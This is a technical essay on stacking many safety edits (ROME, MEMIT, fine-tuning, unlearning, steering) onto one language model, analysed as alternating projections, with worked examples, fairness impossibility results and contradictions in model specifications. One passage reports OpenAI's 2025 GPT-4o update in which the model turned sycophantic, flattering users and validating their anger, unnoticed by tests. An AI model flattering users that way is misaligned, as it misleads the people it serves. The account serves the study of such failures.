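# Stacking many safety edits on one model: convergence, oscillation and hidden conflict

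## Safety edits and how they accumulate

A safety edit is a change that a developer makes to a trained AI model so that it meets one more behavioural requirement, such as refusing to help with a poisoning or no longer repeating a private person's address. Most of these models are large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage. They run chatbots and coding assistants. Training one from scratch is slow and expensive, so developers correct the released model instead. These corrections accumulate, and because they all act on the same network, a new one can disturb earlier ones.

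*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a vendor that releases a major version of its model once or twice a year. Customers find safety gaps between releases, and the vendor wants to send out a small fix without waiting for the next version. Suppose the first fix reduces toxic language, a second one a month later reduces gender bias in answers about professions, and by the end of the year the vendor has shipped a hundred fixes, all without retraining the model. The vendor tested the toxicity fix on the day it went out, before the other ninety-nine were added, so the result may no longer hold.

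Stacking safety edits resembles alternating projections, a process mathematicians have long studied, in which a point moves to the nearest place in one set, then to the nearest place in another, and so on down a list. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, showed that a simple model trained on one task after another moves in exactly this way. Linear regression is far simpler than a language model, so applying the geometry to safety edits is an inference, but it provides precise terms for describing what can go wrong.

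### Ways to make an edit

A closed-form weight edit uses a formula, with no training, to compute new values for some of a network's weights. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, give the example of ProFS, a method for reducing toxic output. It compares the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on toxic and non-toxic passages and extracts a few directions, the columns of a matrix V, along which the two differ most. It then multiplies selected weight matrices by I − VVᵀ, which filters those directions out of what the layers pass on. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edit weights to reduce lying on instruction. They ask a model the same 25 questions twice, once with an instruction to lie and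 once with an instruction to answer truthfully, and record which inputs to each weight matrix are more active under the instruction to lie. They score each weight by multiplying its size by this contrast, then rescale the top-scoring 4% in each matrix.

Short fine-tuning continues the original training for a few steps on examples of the wanted behaviour. An adapter confines that training to a small add-on. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original matrices and learns a compact correction to them. For a classifier, *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds only one neuron per mistake to the last feed-forward layer and trains that neuron to fire only on that mistake. Much of this work began with factual errors, but *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) applies the same family of techniques to toxic output. Its method,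 DINM, tunes the model on a single example.

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private text, copyrighted books or hazardous biology. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as minimising the sum of two losses. The forget loss falls as the model forgets the targeted material, and the retain loss, multiplied by a weight λ, rises if the model gets worse at everything else. Other methods scramble the activations that the targeted material produces.

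A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Arif and colleagues propose a learned prompt prefix, a short run of trained vectors that the vendor places in front of every input. Activation steering changes the network's activations while it generates text. In the common version that Si and colleagues describe, the developer averages the activations on examples of good behaviour, subtracts the average on examples of bad behaviour, and adds a multiple of the result, called a steering vector, to the activations at chosen layers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers a variant that uses persona vectors, which correspond to character traits. Subtracting a persona vector suppresses a trait that earlier fine-tuning accidentally introduced.

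These methods differ in which numbers they change. A developer also chooses the entries of a prefix or a steering vector, so we can treat them as extra parameters of the model. If we do, the geometry below covers every kind of edit in this list, though it fits changes to the weights most directly.

### A model with two parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that training has set. A language model has billions of them, but a model with only two is easier to picture. Each possible version of that model can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with one parameter measured across and the other up, and editing the model moves the point.

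The toxicity edit enforces a constraint, which is the set of all points on the sheet that meet the vendor's toxicity requirement. In this example, that constraint is the horizontal line at height zero, and the bias edit's constraint is a line that climbs at 45 degrees and crosses the horizontal one at the origin. The feasible set consists of the points that satisfy every constraint, which here is only the origin. Edits are compatible if their feasible set contains at least one point, and incompatible otherwise. A point in the feasible set is also called a joint solution, since a developer could look for one by training on all the requirements together.

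A projection is the smallest change of parameters that makes one constraint hold. On the sheet, it is the shortest path from the current point to the line, which always meets the line at a right angle. Suppose the released model is at (4, 2). The toxicity edit moves it straight down to (4, 0). The length of that move, two units, is the correction size. The bias edit then moves the model to (2, 2), the nearest point on the diagonal. The bias requirement now holds, but the model is again two units above the toxicity line, the same distance as before the edits.

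A pass applies every edit in the list once, in order. The second pass moves the model to (2, 0) and then to (1, 1). The third ends at (0.5, 0.5), and each further pass halves the remaining distance to the origin.

Forgetting and retention measure how well earlier edits survive later ones. Forgetting is the average error on earlier edits after later ones are made. Evron and colleagues average the squared error over every task the model has seen, including the latest. In the example, the squared error after the first pass is 4 on toxicity and 0 on bias, so forgetting is 2. After the second pass, forgetting falls to 0.5. Retention is the share of earlier edits that still hold. Huang and colleagues measure it by running the final model on every mistake they have corrected and counting how many answers are still right. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) uses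 a similar measure that averages a graded score where marking answers right or wrong would be too coarse.

Forgetting and retention can give conflicting results. After ten passes, the model in the example is within 0.004 of the toxicity line, so forgetting is almost zero, but the model still doesn't meet the toxicity constraint exactly, so retention is zero. Reporting retention therefore requires a tolerance. If the vendor accepts any point within one unit of the line, the toxicity edit fails after the first pass and holds after the second.

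The shape of a constraint set also matters, because much of projection theory assumes that sets are convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Lines, strips and filled discs are convex, but rings and crescents are not. Every point on a ring's inner edge is equally far from the centre, so there is no single smallest change that moves a point from the centre to the ring. Constraint sets for neural networks are not guaranteed to be convex. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the parameters of the original and swapped versions usually changes it.

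### Convergence, oscillation and hidden conflict

Convergence means that the model's distance from every constraint shrinks to zero as the passes continue. Edits can interfere with one another and still converge. In the toxicity and bias example, the bias edit pushes the model off the toxicity line on every pass, but each push is half as large as the last, so the distance shrinks to zero.

Oscillation means that each edit undoes another on every pass and the damage does not fade. If we replace the diagonal with a line parallel to the toxicity line and one unit above it, no point lies on both lines, so the edits are incompatible. The model moves from (4, 0) up to (4, 1) and back on every pass, and the corrections stay the same size. A limit cycle is a fixed loop of parameter settings that repeated passes approach, as they do here. A vendor could request conflicting edits like these without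 noticing. For example, one edit might make the model answer every question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, while another makes it refuse any question whose answer would help someone plan an overdose.

Checking edits in pairs cannot rule out oscillation. For example, the models that satisfy each of three edits may form a line, and the three lines may enclose a triangle. Each pair of lines crosses, so any two edits are compatible, but no point lies on all three lines. Repeated passes through the edits then move the model towards a closed loop that touches each line once.

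Hidden conflict occurs when an earlier constraint fails and none of the tests in use reveals it. Convergence and oscillation depend only on where the parameters go, but hidden conflict also depends on what the developer measures. Developers can't observe a constraint directly, so they score the model's answers to a finite set of prompts. A model can pass such a test while its parameters are far from satisfying the constraint. For instance, a toxicity test with only English prompts would miss slurs that have come back in Portuguese.

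*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a real failure of this type. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Together, by OpenAI's early assessment, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI first adjusted the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and then withdrew the update. The parallel with stacked edits is loose, since OpenAI combined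 the changes in a new round of training instead of applying them one on top of another, but the problem escaped notice in the same way.

A single stack of edits can show both oscillation and hidden conflict. This happens in the example of the two parallel lines if the vendor tests only its newest edit. The toxicity test passes right after the toxicity edit, and the rival's test passes right after the rival edit. The vendor therefore logs only successes, even though the model always fails one of the two requirements.

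### One pass, in the order of discovery

Developers usually apply an edit once, when a problem turns up, and then move on to the next problem. They seldom make the repeated passes described here.

Edits accumulate partly because errors need to be fixed quickly. Huang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer in an online service goes on misleading people until someone corrects it. They therefore define sequential editing as a stream in which the editor takes each example in turn and edits the model only if its answer is wrong. The definition requires each new edit to preserve the results of past ones, but it includes no step for revisiting them. Another reason is the cost of retraining. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA model, which took 21 days to train on 2,048 processors and cost more than $2.4 million, and they present editing as a way to make spot-fixes between such training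 runs.

Developers also can't choose when problems arrive. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that individuals, copyright holders and content moderators may request deletions at any point while a model is in service. A provider can collect these requests and process them in rounds, but the rounds are still spread over time. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) adds that new regulations, outdated knowledge and tighter computing budgets can also prompt changes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Several of the company's models had started mentioning goblins in their metaphors. By the time staff traced the habit to a reward for a "nerdy" personality, training of the next model, GPT-5.5, had already begun, so they added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of the company's coding product.

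With unlearning, a second pass may be impossible. In the setting that Belieni and colleagues study, the developer no longer has the data behind earlier deletions when a new request comes in. People often request deletion for privacy, and a company that has promised to erase someone's records cannot keep a copy for a second pass.

The order in which problems happen to be discovered therefore affects where the model ends up. In the two-parameter example, fixing toxicity first and bias second leaves the model at (2, 2), while the reverse order takes it through (3, 3) to (3, 0). In both cases the later requirement is met exactly and the earlier one is broken. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call the gap between the results of the two orders "order sensitivity" and want it to be small. Pan and Wang set a stricter standard, that the final behaviour should not depend on the order at all and that no request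 should undo an earlier one. A single pass of edits can meet that standard if the two lines are at right angles, but not if they cross at 45 degrees, as they do in the example.

A guarantee that compatible edits settle after many passes is also of limited use to a vendor that makes only one pass. At (2, 2) the model is on its way to a point where both requirements hold, but it gets there only if someone applies the toxicity edit again. To do that, the vendor must have kept whatever it used to make the edit the first time.

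## Writing an edit as a projection

Some editing methods are exact projections. ROME (rank-one model editing), a formula for changing a single fact, moves one of the model's weight matrices to the nearest matrix that satisfies the new requirement. Ordinary training also projects a linear model's weights in this way if it runs until the error is gone. These results concern facts and simple models, not safety edits, but they show what a constraint looks like inside a network and why one edit disturbs another.

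### Changing one stored output

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, after tracing where GPT models recall facts. They found that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers play a decisive role in recall when the model processes the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name. Each block has two weight matrices, and ROME changes the second one in a single layer. This matrix, W, multiplies a list of numbers, the key k, to produce another list, the value v = Wk. For "Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark and the value encodes what the model has stored about it, including its location in Seattle.

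Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME finds the key, k\*, and a value, v\*, before it changes any weights. It computes k\* by putting 50 short random texts in front of the name and averaging the results. It then searches for a v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v\* replaces the block's output. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the landmark as the same kind of thing.

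Many matrices return v\* for k\*. ROME picks the one that fits the other stored associations best. If the columns of K are the other keys and the columns of V are their values, the problem is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to the stored pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ changes this condition to ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ, and the constraint then fixes Λ. The numerator of Λ is the gap between the wanted and current outputs, and the denominator scales the update so that it closes the gap exactly. Nobody can list the keys a model stored in training,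 so Meng and colleagues estimate C once, from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### Each edit is a Kaczmarz step

Because W is the best fit, its remaining error is perpendicular to every change a new matrix could make to the stored outputs. By Pythagoras, ‖ŴK − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖². The edit can't affect the first term on the right, so ROME minimises the second, which is the total squared change in those outputs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) uses this form of the objective from the start.

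The quantity ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖ measures the distance between two weight matrices by how much their outputs differ for the keys in K. The matrices that return v\* for k\* form a flat, convex set, and ROME moves W to the nearest point in that set, so each edit is a projection in a weighted norm. After the first edit, W is no longer the best fit to the original pairs, but the same formula still gives the nearest point to the current matrix. Later edits therefore preserve whatever the current matrix returns, including any damage from earlier edits.

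The Kaczmarz method, which the Polish mathematician Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937, solves a system of linear equations by satisfying one equation at a time. To make a·w = b hold, it moves w to the nearest point where it does:

w ← w + (b − a·w) a / ‖a‖².

If C is the identity matrix, ROME applies this step to each row of W. Otherwise, we can rescale the keys to k̃ = C^(−1/2)k and the matrix to W̃ = WC^(1/2). The outputs stay the same, since W̃k̃ = Wk, and the ROME update becomes W̃ + (v\* − W̃k̃)k̃ᵀ/‖k̃‖², which is a Kaczmarz step. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (Zou, Ren and Liu, 2026) derives the same expression for a language model with a small memory that it rewrites at every token, where each write is the smallest change that makes a key return its value.

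Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what a sequence of ROME edits does to earlier ones. When edit i follows edit j, the output for edit j's key shifts by

p × (the gap that edit i closes), where p = k̃ᵢ·k̃ⱼ / ‖k̃ᵢ‖².

The shift is zero only if the rescaled keys are at right angles. If the keys have equal length, p is the cosine of the angle between them. Hu and colleagues computed p for pairs drawn from 128 subjects in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were close to zero, and they were closer to zero in larger models, but the keys overlapped somewhat in every layer of every model.

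A few pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, p for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. ROME normally edits a middle layer, where this pair may overlap less, but Hu and colleagues found other overlapping pairs in other layers.

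The detoxifying method ProFS, a safety edit, fits the same description. If the directions it filters out, the columns of V, are perpendicular and of unit length, multiplying by I − VVᵀ gives the nearest matrix, in ordinary distance, whose output has no component along them. The constraint set is again flat, with a target of zero.

### Two edits with similar keys

A matrix with one row and two columns is enough to show the interference. Let C be the identity, and let the output be a score, where 1 means the model answers and 0 means it refuses. Edit 1 makes the model answer a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. Its key is (1, 0) and its target is 1. Edit 2 makes the model refuse a similarly worded question from someone planning an overdose. Its key is (0.8, 0.6) and its target is 0. Both keys have length 1, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees.

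The weights start at (0, 0), and edit 1 moves them to (1, 0). They now return 0.8 for edit 2's key, so edit 2 subtracts 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves the weights at (0.36, −0.48). The weights then return the correct 0 for edit 2's key, but 0.36 instead of 1 for edit 1's key. Forgetting, as measured in the previous section, is about 0.2, the average of 0.64² and 0.

A second pass takes the weights to (1, −0.48) and then to (0.59, −0.79). On each pass, edit 1 closes the remaining gap to its target, which raises edit 2's output by 0.8 of that gap. Edit 2 then removes this excess, which lowers edit 1's output by 0.8 of the excess. Each pass therefore leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the previous gap. After n passes, edit 1's output is 1 − 0.64ⁿ, which is 0.89 after five passes and 0.99 after ten.

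The passes approach the joint solution, (1, −1.33), the only weights that satisfy both edits. Its length is 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the keys. Here sin θ is 0.6, so the length is 1.67. The formula follows from writing the second key as (cos θ, sin θ). The first constraint sets the first weight to 1, and the second constraint then sets the second weight to −cos θ / sin θ. With more than two weights there are many joint solutions, and the shortest has this length.

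| Angle between keys | Edit 1's output after one pass (target 1) | Length of the joint solution |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 37° | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 5.8 |
| 1° | 0.0003 | 57 |

Nearly identical inputs with different targets therefore need very large weights. If the targets are exact opposites, 1 and −1, the length is 1/sin(θ/2), about twice as much at small angles. If the keys are identical, no weights can satisfy both edits. Safety edits may often come close to this, because a dangerous request and a legitimate one can differ by a few words, though how similar their keys are depends on the model and the layer. Large weights also affect other inputs, and the change to the weights keeps growing in long runs of real edits.

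### Softer edits and batches

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, drops the requirement that new keys return their values exactly. Instead it minimises the squared error on the old keys plus the squared error on the new ones. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and R holds the gaps between wanted and current outputs, the change to the matrix is

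Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ has the same role as C in ROME. It is an average over sampled keys, multiplied by a weight λ that is typically 15,000. A larger λ protects old associations more strongly.

With a single new key k\*, this change equals the ROME update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. MEMIT's update therefore has the same direction as ROME's but does not fully satisfy the constraint. Zou and colleagues prove the matching result for their memory, showing that a partial Kaczmarz step exactly minimises a weighted sum of the squared distance moved and the squared remaining error.

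Closing only part of each edit's gap can help preserve earlier edits. In the two-key example, closing 80% of each gap leaves edit 1 at 0.39 after one pass instead of 0.36, but leaves edit 2 at 0.13 instead of 0. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a similar tradeoff in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. When MEMIT made edits one at a time, fewer of them succeeded than with ROME, but the model forgot only about a third as many earlier ones. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, so its softer constraint may not fully explain the difference.

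Gupta and colleagues derived an exact version for batches, which they call EMMET:

Δ = R(K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹.

It projects onto all the constraints in the batch at once. In the two-key example, it would reach (1, −1.33) in a single step. The formula inverts a matrix of overlaps between the new keys, which Gupta and colleagues often found too close to singular to invert reliably. They fixed this by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry. Algebraically, the result is the MEMIT solution with 0.1 as the weight on the old keys, so the stabilised method satisfies the new constraints only approximately.

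All of these methods use only the newest edit or batch. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ROME's "hard writes" with AlphaEdit, which allows only changes that leave the outputs for a chosen set of keys untouched. The paper proposes RLSEdit, which minimises the squared error on every edit so far, plus penalties for moving away from the original weights and outputs. As edits accumulate, RLSEdit updates an approximate solution to all of them together, instead of moving from one constraint to the next.

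### Training a linear model to convergence

Fine-tuning has no closed formula, but in the linear regression of Evron and colleagues' 2022 paper it also ends at the nearest point that meets the constraint. A task there consists of a matrix X, with one example per row, and a list of targets y. The model is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than it needs, so infinitely many settings fit the task perfectly. Training starts from the previous weights and runs gradient descent until the error is zero. Evron and colleagues write the result as

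w_new = the w closest to w_old for which Xw = y.

This happens because each gradient step adds a combination of the rows of X to the weights, while the solutions of Xw = y differ only in directions perpendicular to those rows. The total move is therefore perpendicular to the solution set, which makes it the shortest move that reaches the set. Training on a task with a single example gives a Kaczmarz step, so training on the two edits above as separate tasks takes the weights through the same points, (1, 0) and then (0.36, −0.48). A task with many examples gives a block Kaczmarz step, which satisfies a group of equations together.

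Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, add that the whole training run, however long, is equivalent to a single gradient step of size one on a different objective, half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution set. This lets them apply results about gradient descent to sequences of tasks. Both papers assume that some setting of the weights solves every task, and Evron, Levinstein and colleagues note that this rules out contradictory tasks.

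The regression results carry over to neural networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. These networks are so wide that training barely changes their internal features, and their outputs are close to linear in the weights. Whether a short fine-tuning run on a language model stays near that regime is an empirical question.

### Constraints with a margin

Many safety requirements set a threshold instead of an exact value. For example, a model that refuses a request for poison only needs a refusal score above some level. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*. Each example x has a label y of 1 or −1, and the constraint is that y(w·x) be at least 1. The weights w that satisfy this constraint fill one side of a flat boundary. For a task with several examples, the weights that satisfy every constraint form the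 overlap of these regions, which is convex.

In their setting, training on a task minimises

Σ exp(−y w·x) + (λ/2)‖w − w_old‖².

The first term rewards correct answers with a wide margin, and the regularisation term keeps the new weights near the old ones. As λ shrinks towards zero, the weights grow in proportion to ln(1/λ), but their direction approaches the one that exact projections onto the margin sets would give. For a linear classifier only the direction matters, since the sign of w·x decides the answer. The result holds for almost all datasets in which each task can be solved separately.

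A projection onto a margin set moves the weights only if they violate the margin. If an earlier edit has already made the model refuse strongly enough, the new edit changes nothing.

The 2023 paper also proves the result for weighted distances like the one in ROME, and the weighting can determine which earlier edits survive. If distance in the two-key example is measured only by the change in edit 1's output, edit 2 moves the weights straight from (1, 0) to (1, −1.33) and leaves edit 1 intact. Evron and colleagues show more generally that a distance built from all earlier inputs prevents forgetting in linear regression when a joint solution exists. They also give a classification example in which the same weighting fails.

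ROME computes its weighting from Wikipedia text and keeps it fixed as edits accumulate, so earlier edits get no special protection. This could matter more for safety edits than for facts. Disguised requests for poison are rare in Wikipedia, so a later edit might damage the model's response to them while adding little to the distance ROME minimizes. The ROME paper tests only facts, so this concern is an inference from the formula.

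### Where real edits depart from projections

Projection theory assumes that each constraint set stays fixed. In practice, an edit made a second time usually has a slightly different target, because ROME searches for v\* on the current model and earlier edits affect that search. A developer can avoid this by saving the original k\* and v\*, as long as every edit changes the same matrix, because the key is the input to that matrix and the edits don't alter it. Saved keys go out of date with MEMIT, which edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Each change alters the keys that later layers receive, so the algorithm recomputes them after every layer.

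The code may not match the formula either. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released ROME code mixed two versions of the key, using the average over random prefixes in some places and the key from the plain prompt in others. The resulting update still makes the plain prompt return v\*, but it isn't the smallest change that would do so. It moves along the direction set by the averaged key, and it can be enormous when the two keys overlap little. Gupta and colleagues traced sudden model collapses to this mismatch. Using the averaged key throughout made the updates orders of magnitude smaller.

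Fine-tuning rarely runs until the error is zero. Evron and colleagues (2025) describe training to convergence as a choice that simplifies the analysis. With a single example, stopping early moves the model part of the way to the constraint, much as MEMIT does. With several examples, gradient descent fits the strongest patterns in the data first, so a model stopped early generally lies off the straight line from its starting point to the projection. In classification, Evron and colleagues construct a pair of tasks for which early stopping and weak regularisation end in different directions. The regression result also depends on using plain gradient descent. Adam, a common choice for fine-tuning, scales the step for each parameter separately and need not end at the nearest solution.

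Adapters such as LoRA restrict the rank of the change, which is roughly the number of independent directions it can act on. A ROME update has rank one, so it fits into any adapter on the same matrix. An exact projection for a hundred independent keys can need rank one hundred, which a rank-eight adapter can't represent. Training then produces a different change, which may be larger or miss part of the constraint. Matrices of limited rank also form a non-convex set.

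The largest gap is probably between the constraint a developer writes and the behaviour they want. ROME's constraint covers one key in one layer. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli tested single edits on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found that ROME made the new fact more likely than the old one for every editing prompt and for 97.9% of paraphrases. A fact has a limited number of natural phrasings, but a request for help with a poisoning can take almost any form. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements and takes the key from the last token of the phrase describing the action. The projection can make that key return the chosen value exactly, but another description of the same action produces a different key, which the constraint does not cover.

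## Checking whether all the edits can hold together

The two-key example has a joint solution, which repeated passes approach, but some stacks of edits have no joint solution. A convex feasibility problem is the search for a point that lies in every convex set on a list, and the problem is inconsistent if no such point exists. Censor and Zaknoon (2018), in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*, note that people often run projection methods without knowing whether their problem is consistent, or without wanting to spend the computation to find out. A vendor who adds one edit a month is in much the same position with respect to whether all the edits can hold together.

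A feasible set can be empty for three reasons. The requirements may contradict each other, so that no model could meet them all. The edited part of the model may have too few free parameters. Or a joint solution may exist but lie out of the edits' reach, for instance because the developer limits how far the weights may move. A developer can fix a shortage of parameters by editing more of the model, but has to change the requirements to fix a contradiction.

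### Requirements that contradict each other

Fairness requirements provide a proven case. Suppose a model screens posts for threats in two languages, and the vendor wants it to treat both languages equally. One edit equalises precision, the share of flagged posts that are threats. Another equalises the miss rate, the share of threats the model fails to flag. A third equalises the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts the model flags.

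Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these quantities are tied together by the base rate p, which here is the share of all posts that are threats:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose the base rate of threats is 0.5 in language A and 0.2 in language B, and the model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both. Out of 1,000 posts in language A, 500 are threats, and the model flags 400 of them. Those 400 must make up 80% of everything it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 0.20. Out of 1,000 posts in language B, it flags 160 of the 200 threats and 40 of the 800 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 0.05. Given these base rates, once the vendor has fixed precision and the miss rate, the false positive rates are determined too.

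Any two of the three edits can hold together, but the remaining quantity then differs between the languages:

| Equal in both languages | What differs | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 0.8, miss rate 0.2 | False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Precision 0.8, false positive rate 0.05 | Miss rate | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Miss rate 0.2, false positive rate 0.05 | Precision | 0.94 | 0.80 |

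As long as the model catches some threats, all three can be equal only if the base rates are equal or every flagged post is a threat.

Chouldechova worked this out for COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The tool's maker replied that its precision was the same for both groups. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal miss rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

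Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They require a score to mean the same probability in both groups. They also require the groups to have equal average scores among people who have the predicted property, and equal average scores among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are computed, so a larger network or a better editing method would not help. Allowing a small tolerance doesn't help much either, since they also show that the conditions can nearly hold only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

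### Contradictions in written specifications

Most behavioural requirements are written in ordinary language, where contradictions are harder to prove. AI companies set out such requirements in documents called model specifications or constitutions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a large-scale search for conflicts in these documents.

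They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote more than 410,000 user requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, including variants in which the user clearly favoured one side. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and a language model rated from 0 to 6 how far each answer favoured or opposed each value. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

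Companies train their models differently, so disagreement between those models doesn't prove that a specification contradicts itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using a majority vote of three language models to judge compliance. All five answers broke the specification for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% in a sample where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose with disagreement, from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. If five quite different answers all break the specification, there may be no answer that complies.

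In one example, a request could have served legitimate research or caused harm. Helping with it violated the specification's safety restrictions, and refusing violated its principle to "assume best intentions". Two safety edits based on those passages would be incompatible for that request.

These percentages count suspected rather than proven contradictions. All five models might share a fault from training, and a verdict of "ambiguous" from the judges counted as a failure. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the rate at the high end rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. The requests were designed to force conflicts, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

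*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the training algorithm and the people who label training examples end up choosing between them. The same could happen with safety edits. A projection needs a definite target for every example, so whoever writes the targets has to settle the conflict, and may not notice doing so.

### Too few free parameters

Requirements that don't contradict each other can still be too many for the weights being edited. Suppose each edit requires an exact output for one key, as in ROME. Each row of the edited matrix must then satisfy one linear equation per edit, and the unknowns are the n weights in that row. If the keys are generic, meaning no special relation holds between them, any n edits can hold together whatever their targets. With more than n edits, a solution exists only if the extra targets happen to match the outputs already determined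 by the first n. In the two-key example, the two edits fix the row's two weights at (1, −1.33). Those weights give an output of −0.47 for the key (0.6, 0.8), so a third edit with that key and any other target would leave the feasible set empty.

Yes/no constraints leave more room. Suppose an edit only requires the score for one input to be positive (answer) or negative (refuse). N such edits can make 2ᴺ different lists of demands. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how many of these lists a linear model with n weights can meet. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, give the formula as

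C(N, n) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n−1)].

It assumes that the inputs are in general position, which means that any n or fewer of them are linearly independent.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one input at a time. Take a list of demands that the model can already meet. If some weights that meet it also give the new input a score of exactly zero, turning them slightly makes that score positive or negative, so the model can meet either new demand. Otherwise it can meet only one of them. Requiring a score of zero removes one dimension, so C(N, n−1) lists can be extended both ways. This gives

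C(N+1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n−1).

With two weights and four inputs, the linear model can meet 8 of the 16 possible lists of yes/no demands. In general, with n weights and N inputs, the fraction of lists it can meet equals the chance of getting fewer than n heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. When N is at most n, that chance is 1, so the model can meet every list. When there are twice as many demands as weights (N = 2n), there are 2n−1 tosses, which must give either fewer than n heads or fewer than n tails, but not both. These outcomes are equally likely, so the model has exactly a one-half chance of meeting a random list.

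The change around that point is abrupt in large models. With 1,000 weights, a random list of 1,800 demands is impossible to meet about once in a million times, while a random list of 2,200 can be met about once in 100,000 times. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) gives the general result that, for lists any fixed percentage shorter or longer than twice the number of weights, the chance of the unlikely outcome shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows.

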